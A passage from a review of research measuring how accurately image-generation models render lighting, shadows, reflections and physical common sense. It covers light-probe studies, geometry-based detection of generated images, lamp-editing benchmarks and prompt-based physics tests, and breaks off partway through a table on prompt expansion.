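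A second rule fixed the number of white cells in the whole grid. Although this rule involves all 36 cells, the models learned it about as fast as the easiest version of the first rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a rule matters more than how much of the picture it covers. A count is a simple sum, whereas the even-number rule depends on every combination of cells in a group.

They also found that more data helped, which Han and colleagues had not seen. With groups of six, models trained on about 4,000 grids or more learned the rule before they started memorising the grids, while models trained on about 2,000 or fewer started memorising first.

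These results don't contradict Task A, because the rules are of different kinds. Wang and colleagues rounded every cell to black or white before checking it, which erases small errors. A shadow's length can take any value, so small errors remain.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied continuous quantities in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, but they gave the model each value as a number. After training on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, the model drew unseen radii within that range correctly 96.8% of the time. It drew arrows at unseen angles with an average error of about half a degree. A circle counted as correct if its radius was within roughly 5% of the required value, a looser test than the 1% used in Task A. Still, the results suggest that drawing a precise length is not the main difficulty in Task A, where the model had to work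 out a shadow's length from a sun it was drawing at the same time.

Outside the training range, accuracy on size fell to 51.5%, and using eight times as many pictures didn't help. If the same is true of light, a model should make its worst shadow errors at sun heights that are rare in its training photographs.

Task A left out the effect of the sun's height, but Da, Shivakoti and colleagues (2026) included it in the *ShadeBench* dataset. They calculated the sun's position from the place, date and time, and simulated the shade that buildings in 34 cities would cast at different hours and seasons. Researchers can use these simulations to test how accurately generative models draw shade.

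### Noon sky, midnight street

A shadow of the wrong length puts two slightly different times of day in one image. In the worked example, a sun about 27 degrees above the horizon would cast the 4-unit shadow, and a sun at about 18 degrees would cast the 6-unit shadow. The sun's height changes by at most 15 degrees an hour, so the two shadows would occur at least half an hour apart. The experiments suggest that diffusion models will often make mistakes of this size.

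The rule that sky and street must show the same time of day is more like a coarse rule, because it allows two broad regions, day and night, with only twilight between them. The models in Task A almost never broke a coarse rule. Overall brightness should also be easy to learn, as the fixed count of white cells was, because it is a sum over many pixels. These results therefore leave a need for a further explanation of why models generate a noon sky over a midnight street.

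The training data may provide part of the explanation. Every picture in Task A obeyed the coarse rule, but a large model may well have been trained on composites and paintings that break it.

Incomplete learning is another possibility. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on artificial data with five levels of rules, from local to global. Learning all five would have taken about 10,000 examples. With 1,024, the model learned only the lower levels, so its output made sense locally but not as a whole. This explanation fits unusual scenes better than ordinary streets, because a large model's training data includes many images of ordinary streets.

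The prompt is a more likely cause. In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) tested whether the physical effects that large models draw, such as reflections, depend on the object that causes them. Lu had also worked on the sun and shadow experiments. In ordinary generation, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a version of FLUX.1 drew the expected effect 80.4% of the time, as judged by a vision-language model. Yu and Lu then erased the effect from finished pictures and had the models fill the gap. With both the prompt and the object present, the success rate was 81.1%, barely higher. It fell to 2.2% when they removed the prompt and left the object.

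In a further test, Yu and Lu left a reflection in the picture that contradicted the prompt, such as a green reflection when the prompt called for a red ball. The models drew the object in the prompt 94% of the time and matched the reflection only 0.4% of the time. Yu and Lu conclude that the models draw both the object and its effect from the words and do little to make the two agree. The 2.2% figure may exaggerate this, because models trained to rely on prompts may fill any gap badly without a prompt.

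None of these tests involved the time of day, but they support the idea that a model could draw a noon sky and glowing lamps separately if the prompt mentions both. A plain request for "a city street" contains no such conflict, so it should produce this error much less often.

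## Measurements of light and geometry in generated images

A program can check a simple drawing of a sun, a pole and a shadow because each coloured shape represents a known object. Realistic pictures are harder to check because text-to-image models do not record where the light was meant to be, so researchers have to work it out from the picture. The easiest way is to use a light probe, an object of known shape or position such as a grey sphere or a lamp. In 2022 Farid used spheres in wholly generated pictures. By 2026 other researchers were using models to add spheres to real photographs or switch on lamps in them, so that they could compare the results with the real light.

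### Spheres in an invented garden

Farid chose spheres because their shape is easy to recover. A sphere looks like a circle from every side, apart from lens distortion. Once a program finds the circle's centre and radius, it can calculate which way the surface faces at each pixel. The shading then shows how much light reaches the sphere from each direction.

The simple equation for a matt surface allows for one sun and an even ambient light, but a real garden also has bright patches of sky and light reflected from walls. To describe these, Farid used spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns of light and dark on a sphere. Different amounts of each pattern add up to different arrangements of distant lights, much as pure tones add up to a chord. A matt surface blurs out fine detail in the light, so nine patterns are enough:

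$$I_k = \sum_{j=1}^{9} l_j\,c_j\,Y_j(N_k)$$

As before, $I_k$ is the brightness at pixel $k$ and $N_k$ is the direction the surface faces there. $Y_j(N_k)$ is the value of pattern $j$ in that direction, $c_j$ is a fixed constant, and $l_j$ is the amount of that pattern in the light. The first pattern is uniform and represents ambient light. The next three represent differences between top and bottom, left and right, and front and back, and the last five add finer variation. Only the nine amounts $l_j$ are unknown, and the program picks the values that best fit all the pixels.

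Farid generated 50 pictures with the prompt "a photo of a concrete sphere in a garden" and found 50 photographs of similar spheres on the web, mostly from garden-supply shops. He divided the values for each picture by its ambient term to remove differences in overall brightness, then compared the medians of the two sets. The medians matched fairly well, with an r² of 0.80. The largest difference was in a pattern that represents light from the front and back at once, which measured 0.09 in the generated pictures and −0.13 in the photographs. The lighting also varied more among the generated pictures than among the photographs.

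He then generated ten pictures of gardens with several grey spheres and measured five spheres in each. Under one sun and one sky, all five should give the same nine values. Across the 100 pairs of spheres from the same picture, r² was only 0.54 for the ambient term, 0.69 for the three directional terms and 0.65 for the finer terms. The values differed most for light from the front and back.

Farid concludes that the lighting agrees less well within a picture than it does overall with photographs, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 0.80 comes from medians, which hide most of the variation between pictures, while the lower figures come from individual pairs of spheres. He also didn't measure groups of spheres in real photographs, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

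The ambient term is the most relevant to the impossible street, where the sky and the pavement imply very different amounts of light. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a pale sphere in dim light can look the same as a dark sphere in bright light. Farid suggests that differences in how pale or dark the spheres themselves are may explain the low figure.

### Floors, shadows and mirrors

A month earlier, Farid had tested the geometry of DALL·E 2's pictures, partly by checking whether the lines joining shadows to objects met at a single light. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so a useful test needs at least three. A program can look for the point $v$ that comes closest to all of them by minimising

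$$E(v) = \sum_i \left[n_i \cdot (v - p_i)\right]^2$$

where $p_i$ is a point on line $i$ and $n_i$ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that line. Each term is the squared distance from $v$ to one line. If even the best point is far from some of the lines, the shadows cannot all come from one light. The same calculation works for vanishing points and for reflections in a flat mirror.

| Subject of the prompt | Pictures | Result |
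|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with a tiled floor | 25 | Floor tiles correct to within a few pixels, but counter tops inconsistent with them in every picture |
| Three cubes on a pavement on a sunny day | 25 | Shadows inconsistent with a single light in every picture |
| Toy dinosaur reflected in a mirror | 25 | Reflection obviously disconnected from the scene in 22 pictures |

Farid also applied the line test to two of the better reflections, and both failed. But the general character of the light was right, with crisp shadows for cubes on a sunny day and none for cubes on a cloudy day. He describes the shadows and structures as generally consistent locally but not globally. Kamb and Ganguli's theory of locally matched patches would predict a similar pattern, though Farid's test can't show that locality was the cause.

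*VISTAR* (2025), a set of tests for text-to-image models, automates part of this work. It pairs 16 descriptions of light directions, such as light from the upper left front, with exact directions in three dimensions. A program finds the objects and shadows in a generated image and matches them to estimate where the light comes from. When people compared two images, the program's scores predicted their preference 79.8% of the time. This agreement supports using the scores to measure apparent realism, but it can't confirm that the program's estimates are physically accurate.

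### Recognising generated pictures from geometry

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested geometry on a much larger scale in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* They used software to caption 525,000 real images of rooms and outdoor scenes. Four image generators then made pictures from the captions, so the real and generated sets showed similar subjects.

A generated picture can have subtle pixel patterns that give it away even if its geometry is perfect. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and used it to select difficult test pictures. One difficult set contained pictures on which this classifier did no better than chance, and another contained pictures it had classified wrongly. They then trained three more classifiers that never saw the pixels directly:

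- **Objects and shadows:** the classifier received only the outlines of objects and their shadows.
- **Perspective fields:** the classifier received a map of how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.
- **Lines:** the classifier received only the straight line segments found in the picture.

The classifiers' scores are areas under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a classifier will rate a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the test sets, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. Where the pixel classifier had done no better than chance, the line classifier reached 0.82 on indoor scenes and the perspective classifier reached 0.84 on outdoor scenes.

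The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They did not work well on images from DeepFloyd.

Shadows were the weakest clue. Among the difficult Stable Diffusion XL images, the shadow classifier detected about 65% of the indoor scenes and 59% of the outdoor ones, while each of the other two classifiers detected more than 80%. Only 2 to 3% of the images went undetected by all three. These percentages cover only generated images, so they do not show how often the classifiers would wrongly flag a real photograph.

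A high AUC does not show how many generated images are physically impossible. A classifier might succeed because generated rooms tend to be framed differently or have fewer shadows, even if every shadow is correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics about lines and shadows could distinguish generated images better than chance, though their trained classifiers did better. They also made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the classifiers. Some highlighted real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

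The shadow classifier would probably miss many mixed day and night scenes because the outlines it uses contain no information about brightness. It would not flag a noon sky over a dark pavement unless the shadows also had odd shapes or positions.

### Forensics and repair

Farid, like Sarkar and colleagues, hoped such errors would help investigators identify generated pictures. Sarkar and colleagues report that geometry worked better than existing detectors based on local pixel patterns, but their hardest tests used pictures chosen because a pixel classifier had failed on them. Farid also suggested that generators could deliberately include slight perspective errors that most people would overlook but software could detect.

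Diffusion models now produce shading realistic enough to make older lighting tests for faces less reliable, according to *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026). The paper proposes examining shiny highlights instead, because they depend on more physical properties at once and should be harder to imitate.

Users can also repair geometric errors by hand. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) describes a tool for correcting buildings whose parallel edges fail to converge. The user marks the correct vanishing point, the wrong outline and the desired outline, which takes at least five taps. A version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 further trained on 50,024 street images from London then redraws only the area between the outlines.

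The table shows how often the vanishing point came within 3 degrees of the target.

| Source of the pictures | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| PixArt-α | 76.0% | 88.6% |

With a looser limit of 10 degrees, 90.8% of the Stable Diffusion pictures passed before repair and 91.0% afterwards, so the tool mostly corrected small errors. Okumura and colleagues note that the tool works on buildings but not on road markings, and that a person has to decide which edges are meant to be parallel. The tool cannot fix lighting.

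### Grey spheres in real photographs

Farid thought larger models might eventually learn consistent perspective, while Sarkar and colleagues suspected that generators would need a new design as well as more data. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same lighting test so they could compare old models with new ones and small models with large ones.

The researchers used a collection of indoor photographs in which a motorised flash had lit each scene from different directions. After filtering, 23,023 photographs of 1,006 scenes remained. Each photograph contained two real spheres, one grey and one chrome. The researchers covered both with flat grey circles and had a model generate two matt grey spheres in their place. Shading these correctly required inferring the direction of the light from the rest of the room.

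A program then found the painted spheres and discarded unusable ones, such as spheres without proper shading. For each remaining sphere, it adjusted a computer-rendered sphere until the two matched, which gave an estimate of the main light's direction. The error is the angle between that direction and the real one:

$$\theta = \arccos(g \cdot r)$$

Here $g$ and $r$ are arrows of length 1, with $g$ pointing toward the light implied by the painted sphere and $r$ toward the real light. An error of 0 degrees is perfect, and an error of 90 degrees could mean that the model lit the sphere from the side when the real light was overhead.

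| Model | Released | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | November 2024 | 11.38° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 11.92° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 15.68° |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 15.80° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 16.74° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 24.77° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 28.17° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 34.84° |

The sun moves across the sky by at most 15 degrees an hour. If it had been the light source in these rooms, an error of 11 degrees would mean that the light on the sphere came from a time of day at least about 45 minutes earlier or later than the light in the rest of the picture. An error of 35 degrees would mean a difference of more than two hours. Most of the errors were smaller than 30 to 40 degrees, which is where people in experiments start to notice inconsistent lighting.

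The measurements also contain some error. The program had a median error of 2.55 degrees on computer-rendered spheres with a known light. On the real grey spheres, its estimate differed from the direction shown by the highlight by a median of 9.35 degrees, which Giroux and colleagues treat as an upper bound on its error. The best models may therefore be more accurate than the table shows. The half-degree gap between the top two means little, but measurement error can't explain the result for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

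The medians exclude unusable spheres. About 94% of FLUX.1 Fill's pictures gave a usable one, compared with 39% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 16% for Hunyuan 2.1. Models with fewer usable spheres also tended to have larger errors on the ones that remained, so the medians probably understate how badly the weakest models did.

### Frontal light and the lack of progress

Most models drew the light closer to the camera's direction than it really was. When a typical model painted a sphere as if lit from 20 degrees to one side, the real light was about 36 degrees to that side. Excluding the three worst models, the median error was about 12 degrees for light from the front or from above, 20 to 23 degrees for light from the left or right, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind the sphere.

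Photographers' habits may explain this bias. Farid points out that people usually take pictures with the light behind them, because a subject lit from behind turns into a silhouette. Training data made up of such pictures would contain many more examples of frontal light, but nobody has checked whether it does.

Newer and larger models were not more accurate. No model released after FLUX.1 Fill was more accurate than it, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much less accurate than Stable Diffusion 2. FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, was slightly less accurate than a version with 9 billion. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train models to make attractive pictures, and that correct lighting is a by-product.

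The paper dates its oldest model to December 2021, which looks wrong because the file used is a version of Stable Diffusion XL, which came out in 2023. The trend therefore covers less than the four years described, but the more recent results still show no improvement.

A setting can affect the error more than the choice of model does. When Giroux and colleagues raised the classifier-free guidance weight from 1 to 7, the median error rose from 15.5 to 35.7 degrees for Qwen Edit and from 11.8 to 49.4 degrees for Z-Image Turbo, but changed little for FLUX.1 Fill. They used the recommended settings in their main comparison.

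Colour was easier to get right than direction, and all 16 models had a median colour error below the level at which two colours look clearly different. A model can get the colour roughly right by copying the tint of nearby surfaces, but the tint would not show which side of the sphere should be bright.

### Light that varies across a room

A nearby lamp lights two spheres from slightly different directions. Giroux and colleagues used this to test whether models take account of position. They measured the angle between the two light directions in the painted spheres and subtracted the angle between the real ones:

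$$d = \angle(g_1, g_2) - \angle(r_1, r_2)$$

$d$ is positive when the model exaggerated the variation and negative when it drew too little. The median $d$ was within 5 degrees of zero for 12 of the 16 models and within 14 degrees for all of them. Giroux and colleagues take this as evidence that most models use information about the whole scene rather than only blending each sphere into its surroundings.

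This evidence is weaker than it looks. Positive and negative errors can cancel out in a median, and a model can get the difference between two directions right even when both directions are wrong. Stable Diffusion 2 had a median of −7.3 degrees, which Giroux and colleagues interpret as almost no variation. If they are right, the real variation was probably small, and a median within 5 degrees of zero is only a modest success.

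Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the opposite problem, with a median of 13.3 degrees. It uses attention across the whole picture, while Stable Diffusion 2 uses attention only at coarse resolutions. Giroux and colleagues suggest that full attention lets the model use any light source in the scene when generating each patch, but doesn't ensure that it uses the right one. This would fit the earlier evidence that attention allows consistent lighting but doesn't guarantee it.

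Models do better when the test is less precise. In *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), FLUX.1 Kontext added missing shadows to pictures, and three people who had not seen the correct answers sorted each shadow into one of three directions. Their choice matched the correct direction in 85.9% of scenes, compared with 33.3% by chance. When the model was asked to fix a shadow on the wrong side, it succeeded in 83.2% of scenes. An error of 10 or 15 degrees would often leave a shadow in the same category, so these results are compatible with the errors that Giroux and colleagues measured. Han and colleagues had found a similar gap between coarse and fine rules in their simple drawings.

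### Switching a lamp on and off

A sphere shows whether a model can infer the light in a room. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse problem, whether a model can infer what a lamp lights from the lamp's position. Its 3D-anchored Light Probe benchmark (3DLP) contains about 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes. Each pair shows the same scene with a round bulb on a floor lamp switched on and off. The lamp's base is always visible, so the image shows where the lamp stands.

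The researchers gave each model one photograph from a pair and asked it to switch the lamp on or off, then compared the result with the other photograph. A simple comparison of pixels would be unfair, because a model might reasonably choose a brighter bulb or change the camera's exposure. Küchler and colleagues allow for both. They assume that a correct picture with the lamp on has the form

$$I_G = C\,L + K\,I_{\text{off}}$$

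where $I_{\text{off}}$ is the photograph with the lamp off and $L$ is the light that the real lamp adds at each pixel. $C$ stands for the brightness and colour of the model's lamp, and $K$ stands for changes in exposure and white balance. Both are the same across the whole picture. Dividing by $I_{\text{off}}$ gives a ratio $E$ that shows how much brighter each pixel became:

$$E_G = C\,E_R + (K - C)$$

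The subscripts $G$ and $R$ stand for the generated and real pictures. A correct picture may therefore have different ratios from the real one, but a single multiplication and a single addition must be able to turn one set into the other. To remove these two differences, the researchers subtract the median from every ratio and divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median:

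$$S(E) = \frac{E - \text{median}(E)}{\text{MAD}(E)}$$

Suppose the real lamp makes five parts of a room 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times as bright. A model draws a lamp twice as powerful, which makes the same parts 1.4, 2, 3, 5 and 9 times as bright. Standardisation turns both sets of ratios into −1, −0.625, 0, 1.25 and 3.75, so the model gets a perfect score.

The first score, the Standardised Intensity Error, is the average difference between $S(E_R)$ and $S(E_G)$. It shows whether the light fell in the right places. The second, the Low-Frequency Error, compares how quickly the ratios change from one pixel to the next, excluding the sharpest edges. It shows whether the light fades realistically with distance and across curved surfaces.

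| Model | Intensity error, on | Intensity error, off | Low-frequency error, on | Low-frequency error, off | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.813 | 0.769 | 1.641 | 1.651 | 1.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.882 | 0.871 | 1.641 | 1.652 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.239 | 0.982 | 1.772 | 1.656 | 3.3 |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.571 | 1.303 | 1.710 | 1.691 | 3.8 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.747 | 2.136 | 1.775 | 1.797 | 5.5 |
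| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.336 | 1.887 | 1.933 | 1.734 | 5.5 |

Lower scores are better. Google's Nano Banana Pro came first or tied for first on every measure. For comparison, an unchanged photograph has an intensity error of 39.9 when the task is to switch the lamp on and 59.7 when the task is to switch it off. The unchanged photograph scored better on LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity, than every model's attempt to switch the lamp on, which shows why new scores were needed.

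Nineteen people also made a total of 970 comparisons to check the scores against human judgement. They chose the picture with the lower intensity error about 70% of the time, and about 80% when the scores were furthest apart. The low-frequency error matched their choices less often, especially for pictures in which the lamp was meant to be switched off.

The published averages exclude each model's worst 20% of pictures because some models occasionally misunderstood the task. Including them raises Nano Banana Pro's intensity error for switching lights on from 0.813 to 1.247 but doesn't change the order of the six models. The exclusion matters for studying impossible scenes because the omitted pictures may include the most obviously wrong lighting.

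### Where the lamp edits went wrong

The models made larger intensity errors in areas that received less light from the lamp, which are often far away or lit only by light reflected off other surfaces. When switching the lamp on, the models differed most on mirrors. None of them handled a glass case full of glasses correctly.

In one picture, Flux 2 Max switched off a lamp but left the shadows that a staircase had cast in its light. The picture therefore shows the same room with the lamp both on and off. This is a small indoor version of a mixed day and night scene, though it came from an incomplete edit rather than a scene the model invented.

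All six models had higher errors in the 385 pairs showing real rooms lit by both daylight and lamps than in those with only one kind of light. For example, Nano Banana Pro's intensity error for all pictures was 1.083 with natural light, 1.195 with artificial light and 1.469 with both. Küchler and colleagues call this a marginal trend. When they varied the type and number of background lamps in another experiment, they found no clear effect, so the mixed rooms may have been harder for other reasons, such as more complicated shadows.

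The test could not be run outdoors by day because sunlight overpowered the lamp. Its bulb emitted about 2,450 lumens, which gives roughly 49 lux at two metres, about as much as a bright street lamp provides.

The outdoor test used 100 pairs of photographs taken at night. The models ranked the same overall as they did indoors, but the intensity error for switching on the lamp was much higher for every model and roughly doubled for Nano Banana Pro. The models had to fill in areas that were almost black in the original photograph. They also had to reproduce lens flare, which depends on the camera, so the higher errors do not all reflect mistakes about light in the scene.

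### Vision-language judges

Many tests that grade models on physics prompts use a vision-language model as the judge. GPT Image 1.5 ranks first in most categories of one such test, PICABench, but it tied for last on 3DLP.

Küchler and colleagues therefore showed two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, pairs of pictures with the lamp on. Each pair contained the real photograph and a model's version, and the judge had to choose the one with more realistic lighting. The table shows how often each judge chose the real photograph.

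| Model that made the other picture | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| Flux 2 Max | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Flux 2 Dev | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 65.9% | 67.6% |

A good judge should pick the real photograph most often when the other picture has the worst lighting, so the percentages should rise from top to bottom, but they do not in either column. Both judges also preferred Flux 2 Max's pictures to the real photographs about three-quarters of the time.

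Küchler and colleagues conclude that such judges are unsuitable for measuring light pixel by pixel. A judge may have preferred Flux 2 Max for its exposure or colours, which the 3DLP scores exclude by design. Judges might still notice a noon sky over a midnight street, which is a far larger error than a misplaced highlight on a floor.

### Why the rankings can differ

The sphere test and the lamp test require different skills, so a model could do well on one and poorly on the other. In the sphere test, the model has to infer an unseen light from its effects on a room and then shade one simple object. The shadow that the sphere casts on its surroundings doesn't count toward the score. In the lamp test, the light source is visible, but the model has to predict its effects on every surface, including shadows and reflections.

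The two groups also tested mostly different models. The best model in each test, FLUX.1 Fill for painting spheres and Nano Banana Pro for lamps, was missing from the other. Qwen Edit and FLUX.2 [dev] were in both tests. They had similar errors with spheres, at about 15.5 and 15.8 degrees, but Qwen was clearly better with lamps, with an intensity error less than half as large when switching the lamp off. This comparison is only rough, because the groups used different versions of Qwen and Qwen's sphere figure comes from a smaller set of photographs.

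Neither test measures how often a model generates a scene that mixes day and night. Both start with a real photograph, usually taken indoors, so most of the lighting is already consistent. A model that edits such a photograph well might still put the wrong sky over a street when generating an image from a prompt alone.

Both tests also leave out relative brightness, which is what makes the street scene physically impossible. Giroux and colleagues can't separate the strength of the light from the paleness of the painted sphere, so they measure only the light's direction and colour. Küchler and colleagues accept a lamp of any brightness. They also exclude windows from their scores, because the view outside can change between photographs. A model could therefore draw a lamp brighter than the noon sun seen through a window without lowering its score.

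## Prompt tests of physical common sense

Prompt tests start with only words, unlike the sphere and lamp tests, which start with a real photograph. A researcher writes an implicit prompt, which describes a physical situation without stating the result. For example, the prompt might put an iron block in a container of water, and the researcher checks whether the iron sinks in the picture. Since the prompt doesn't mention sinking, a model can't reach the right result just by drawing what the words describe.

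### From a prompt to a score

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 image models on 1,551 implicit prompts in *OmniPhys*. They drew physical principles from school curricula and PhET, a collection of interactive physics simulations, and kept only those whose effects are visible in a still picture. Of the final 14 principles, six concern mechanics (such as buoyancy and levers), three concern properties of objects (such as melting), and five concern light (straight-line travel, reflection, refraction, diffraction and interference).

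One prompt about light is "A cylindrical candle sits on a table facing a wall-mounted mirror." It is based on the principle that light leaves a mirror at the same angle it arrives, so a reflection appears as far behind the mirror as the object is in front of it. A language model takes the prompt and the principle and generates pairs of checks, each with a yes-or-no question and a statement that the picture must match.

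| Feature | Question | Correct answer | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Is the reflected candle smaller than the actual candle? | No | The candle and its reflection have the same height and width |
| Distance | Is the reflection closer to the mirror than the candle? | No | The reflection is as far behind the mirror as the candle is in front |

The image model makes four pictures from the prompt, and a vision-language judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks each one. The joint score for the whole test is

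$$S = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{jk}\,D_{jk}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. For picture $k$ of prompt $j$, $V_{jk}$ is 1 if the judge answers every question correctly and 0 otherwise, and $D_{jk}$ is 1 if the picture matches every statement and 0 otherwise. Suppose one candle picture passes everything, another passes both questions but fails the distance statement, and the other two each fail a question. Only the first counts, so the prompt scores 0.25.

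A judge applying the checks in the candle example would also fail a correct image if it compared heights in the picture. A reflection is the same size as the object in three dimensions, but it usually looks smaller in a photograph because it appears farther away. If the camera is one metre in front of the candle and the mirror is half a metre behind it, the reflection appears two metres from the camera and looks half as tall as the candle. Three people with physics training reviewed 50 pairs of checks and considered 96% of the statements physically correct. Such problems may be rare, or the reviewers may have been thinking of the real objects rather than the picture.

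### Results for 12 models

The table shows the percentage of pictures that passed all the questions, all the statements, and both.

| Image model | Questions | Statements | Both (joint score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 57.2% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 51.4% | 27.7% | 21.9% |
| Wan2.6 | 49.1% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Emu3.5 | 46.9% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| Z-Image Turbo | 44.9% | 20.4% | 15.6% |
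| Qwen-Image | 37.7% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Infinity | 40.1% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| HiDream | 38.7% | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 40.1% | 15.8% | 11.7% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 39.1% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | 37.1% | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 34.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |

The questions are easier to pass than the statements, partly because a judge that answered two yes-or-no questions at random would still pass a quarter of the pictures. Emu3.5 has 34 billion parameters and Z-Image Turbo has 6 billion, but their joint scores are almost the same. The models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

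Every model was weak in optics. The best commercial models scored above 0.60 on pressure but close to zero on reflection. Farid also found faulty reflections, as did Han and colleagues, so models clearly have trouble with mirrors. But checks like the one on the candle's size could make the scores too low.

An average over the optics prompts would reveal little about outdoor lighting. Of the roughly 380 optics prompts, 224 are about diffraction (the spreading of light around an edge or through a narrow gap), which hardly affects how a street looks. None of the 14 principles concerns how bright a scene is at different times of day.

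Xu and colleagues also compared the judge, Gemini, with people on 200 pictures from FLUX.1. Gemini agreed with the majority of three people 80% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because a judge that failed every picture might have agreed with them more often. Gemini failed about 89% of FLUX.1's pictures in the main test, and if people had failed the same share, such a judge would have agreed with them about 89% of the time.

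### Three earlier tests

Meng, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PhyBench*, scored each picture separately for its scene and its physics. For the prompt "an elephant and a mouse stand on either side of a seesaw", a picture gets the full 2 points for the scene if it shows both animals on a seesaw, but the full 3 points for physics only if the elephant's end is on the ground and the mouse's is in the air. DALL·E 3 drew the seesaw balanced. The separate scores distinguish a failure to draw the scene from a failure to show what would physically happen in it.

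One study tested six image models on 700 prompts and found that they did best on optics. The highest average physics score from human raters was 2.56 out of 3 for optics, compared with 1.71 for mechanics, 1.31 for heat and 0.84 for chemical properties.

The two tests measure different things, which is why this result seems to contradict OmniPhys. PhyBench gives partial credit, and its optics prompts include easy effects, such as a visible beam of light in dusty air. Another prompt describes a straw in a glass of water, which should look broken at the waterline. Any visible break shows that refraction is present, even if the bend is wrong. OmniPhys has harder subjects and gives no credit to a picture that fails any check. The difference resembles the gap between coarse and fine rules that Han and colleagues found.

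*Commonsense-T2I Challenge* (Fu, He et al., 2024) uses pairs of prompts that should lead to opposite results, such as a lightbulb with electricity and one without. The model must get both right, so one that always draws a lit bulb scores nothing. A model that chose between lit and unlit at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

Across 150 pairs, human raters scored DALL·E 3 at 48.9% and Stable Diffusion XL at 24.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, two versions of the newer FLUX.1 scored 19.0% and 28.0%, not a clear improvement on Stable Diffusion XL's 25.2%.

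The textbook test by Lim and colleagues also scores real pictures, which shows how well a good picture can be expected to do. When a picture must pass all five questions, DALL·E 3 succeeds 22.7% of the time in science and 13.3% in history. Real pictures pass only 51.7% and 53.3% of the time, because some questions are flawed or the judge misreads the picture. OmniPhys is equally strict, but Xu and colleagues didn't report a score for real photographs, so we don't know how close to 100% a perfect image model could get on it.

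### The newest image models

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible. They cover nine abilities, including physical consistency (gravity, stress and optics).

The grader measures parts of the picture instead of relying only on a judge's overall impression. One prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. A program draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, and a vision-language model checks their placement. If either is misplaced, the program tries again. Once both are placed correctly, the program calculates whether the line crosses the outline. A real compass needle points north, so this prompt tests whether an image model can follow a geometric instruction, not whether it knows how a compass works.

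The table shows scores for physical consistency. A picture passes the strict test only if it meets every hard requirement in the prompt, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 27.7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 25.6 | 43.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 13.8 | 30.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 10.0 | 18.4 |
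| Nano Banana 2 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 7.4 | 15.1 |

The top two systems were language models that wrote programs to draw the pictures. Their pictures were less attractive, but a program can calculate where a shadow or a jet of water should fall, much as traditional graphics software does.

Among the image generators, newer models did a little better than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's strict score rose from 5.1 for GPT-Image-1 to 8.1 for GPT-Image-2.5, though it dipped to 3.2 in between. Hu and colleagues left out any picture that the program could not measure, so each model's score covers a slightly different set of prompts, and small differences in the table mean little. The low scores reflect the choice of prompts and don't measure how often these models break physical laws in ordinary use.

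### Rewriting the prompt

If an image model can't work out what a prompt implies, a language model can spell it out first. This is called prompt expansion, and some commercial systems do it automatically. Expansion could raise the scores on each of the four physics and common-sense tests.

| Test | Image model | Original prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyBench, heat (out of 3) | DALL·E 3 | 1.09 | 2.46 |
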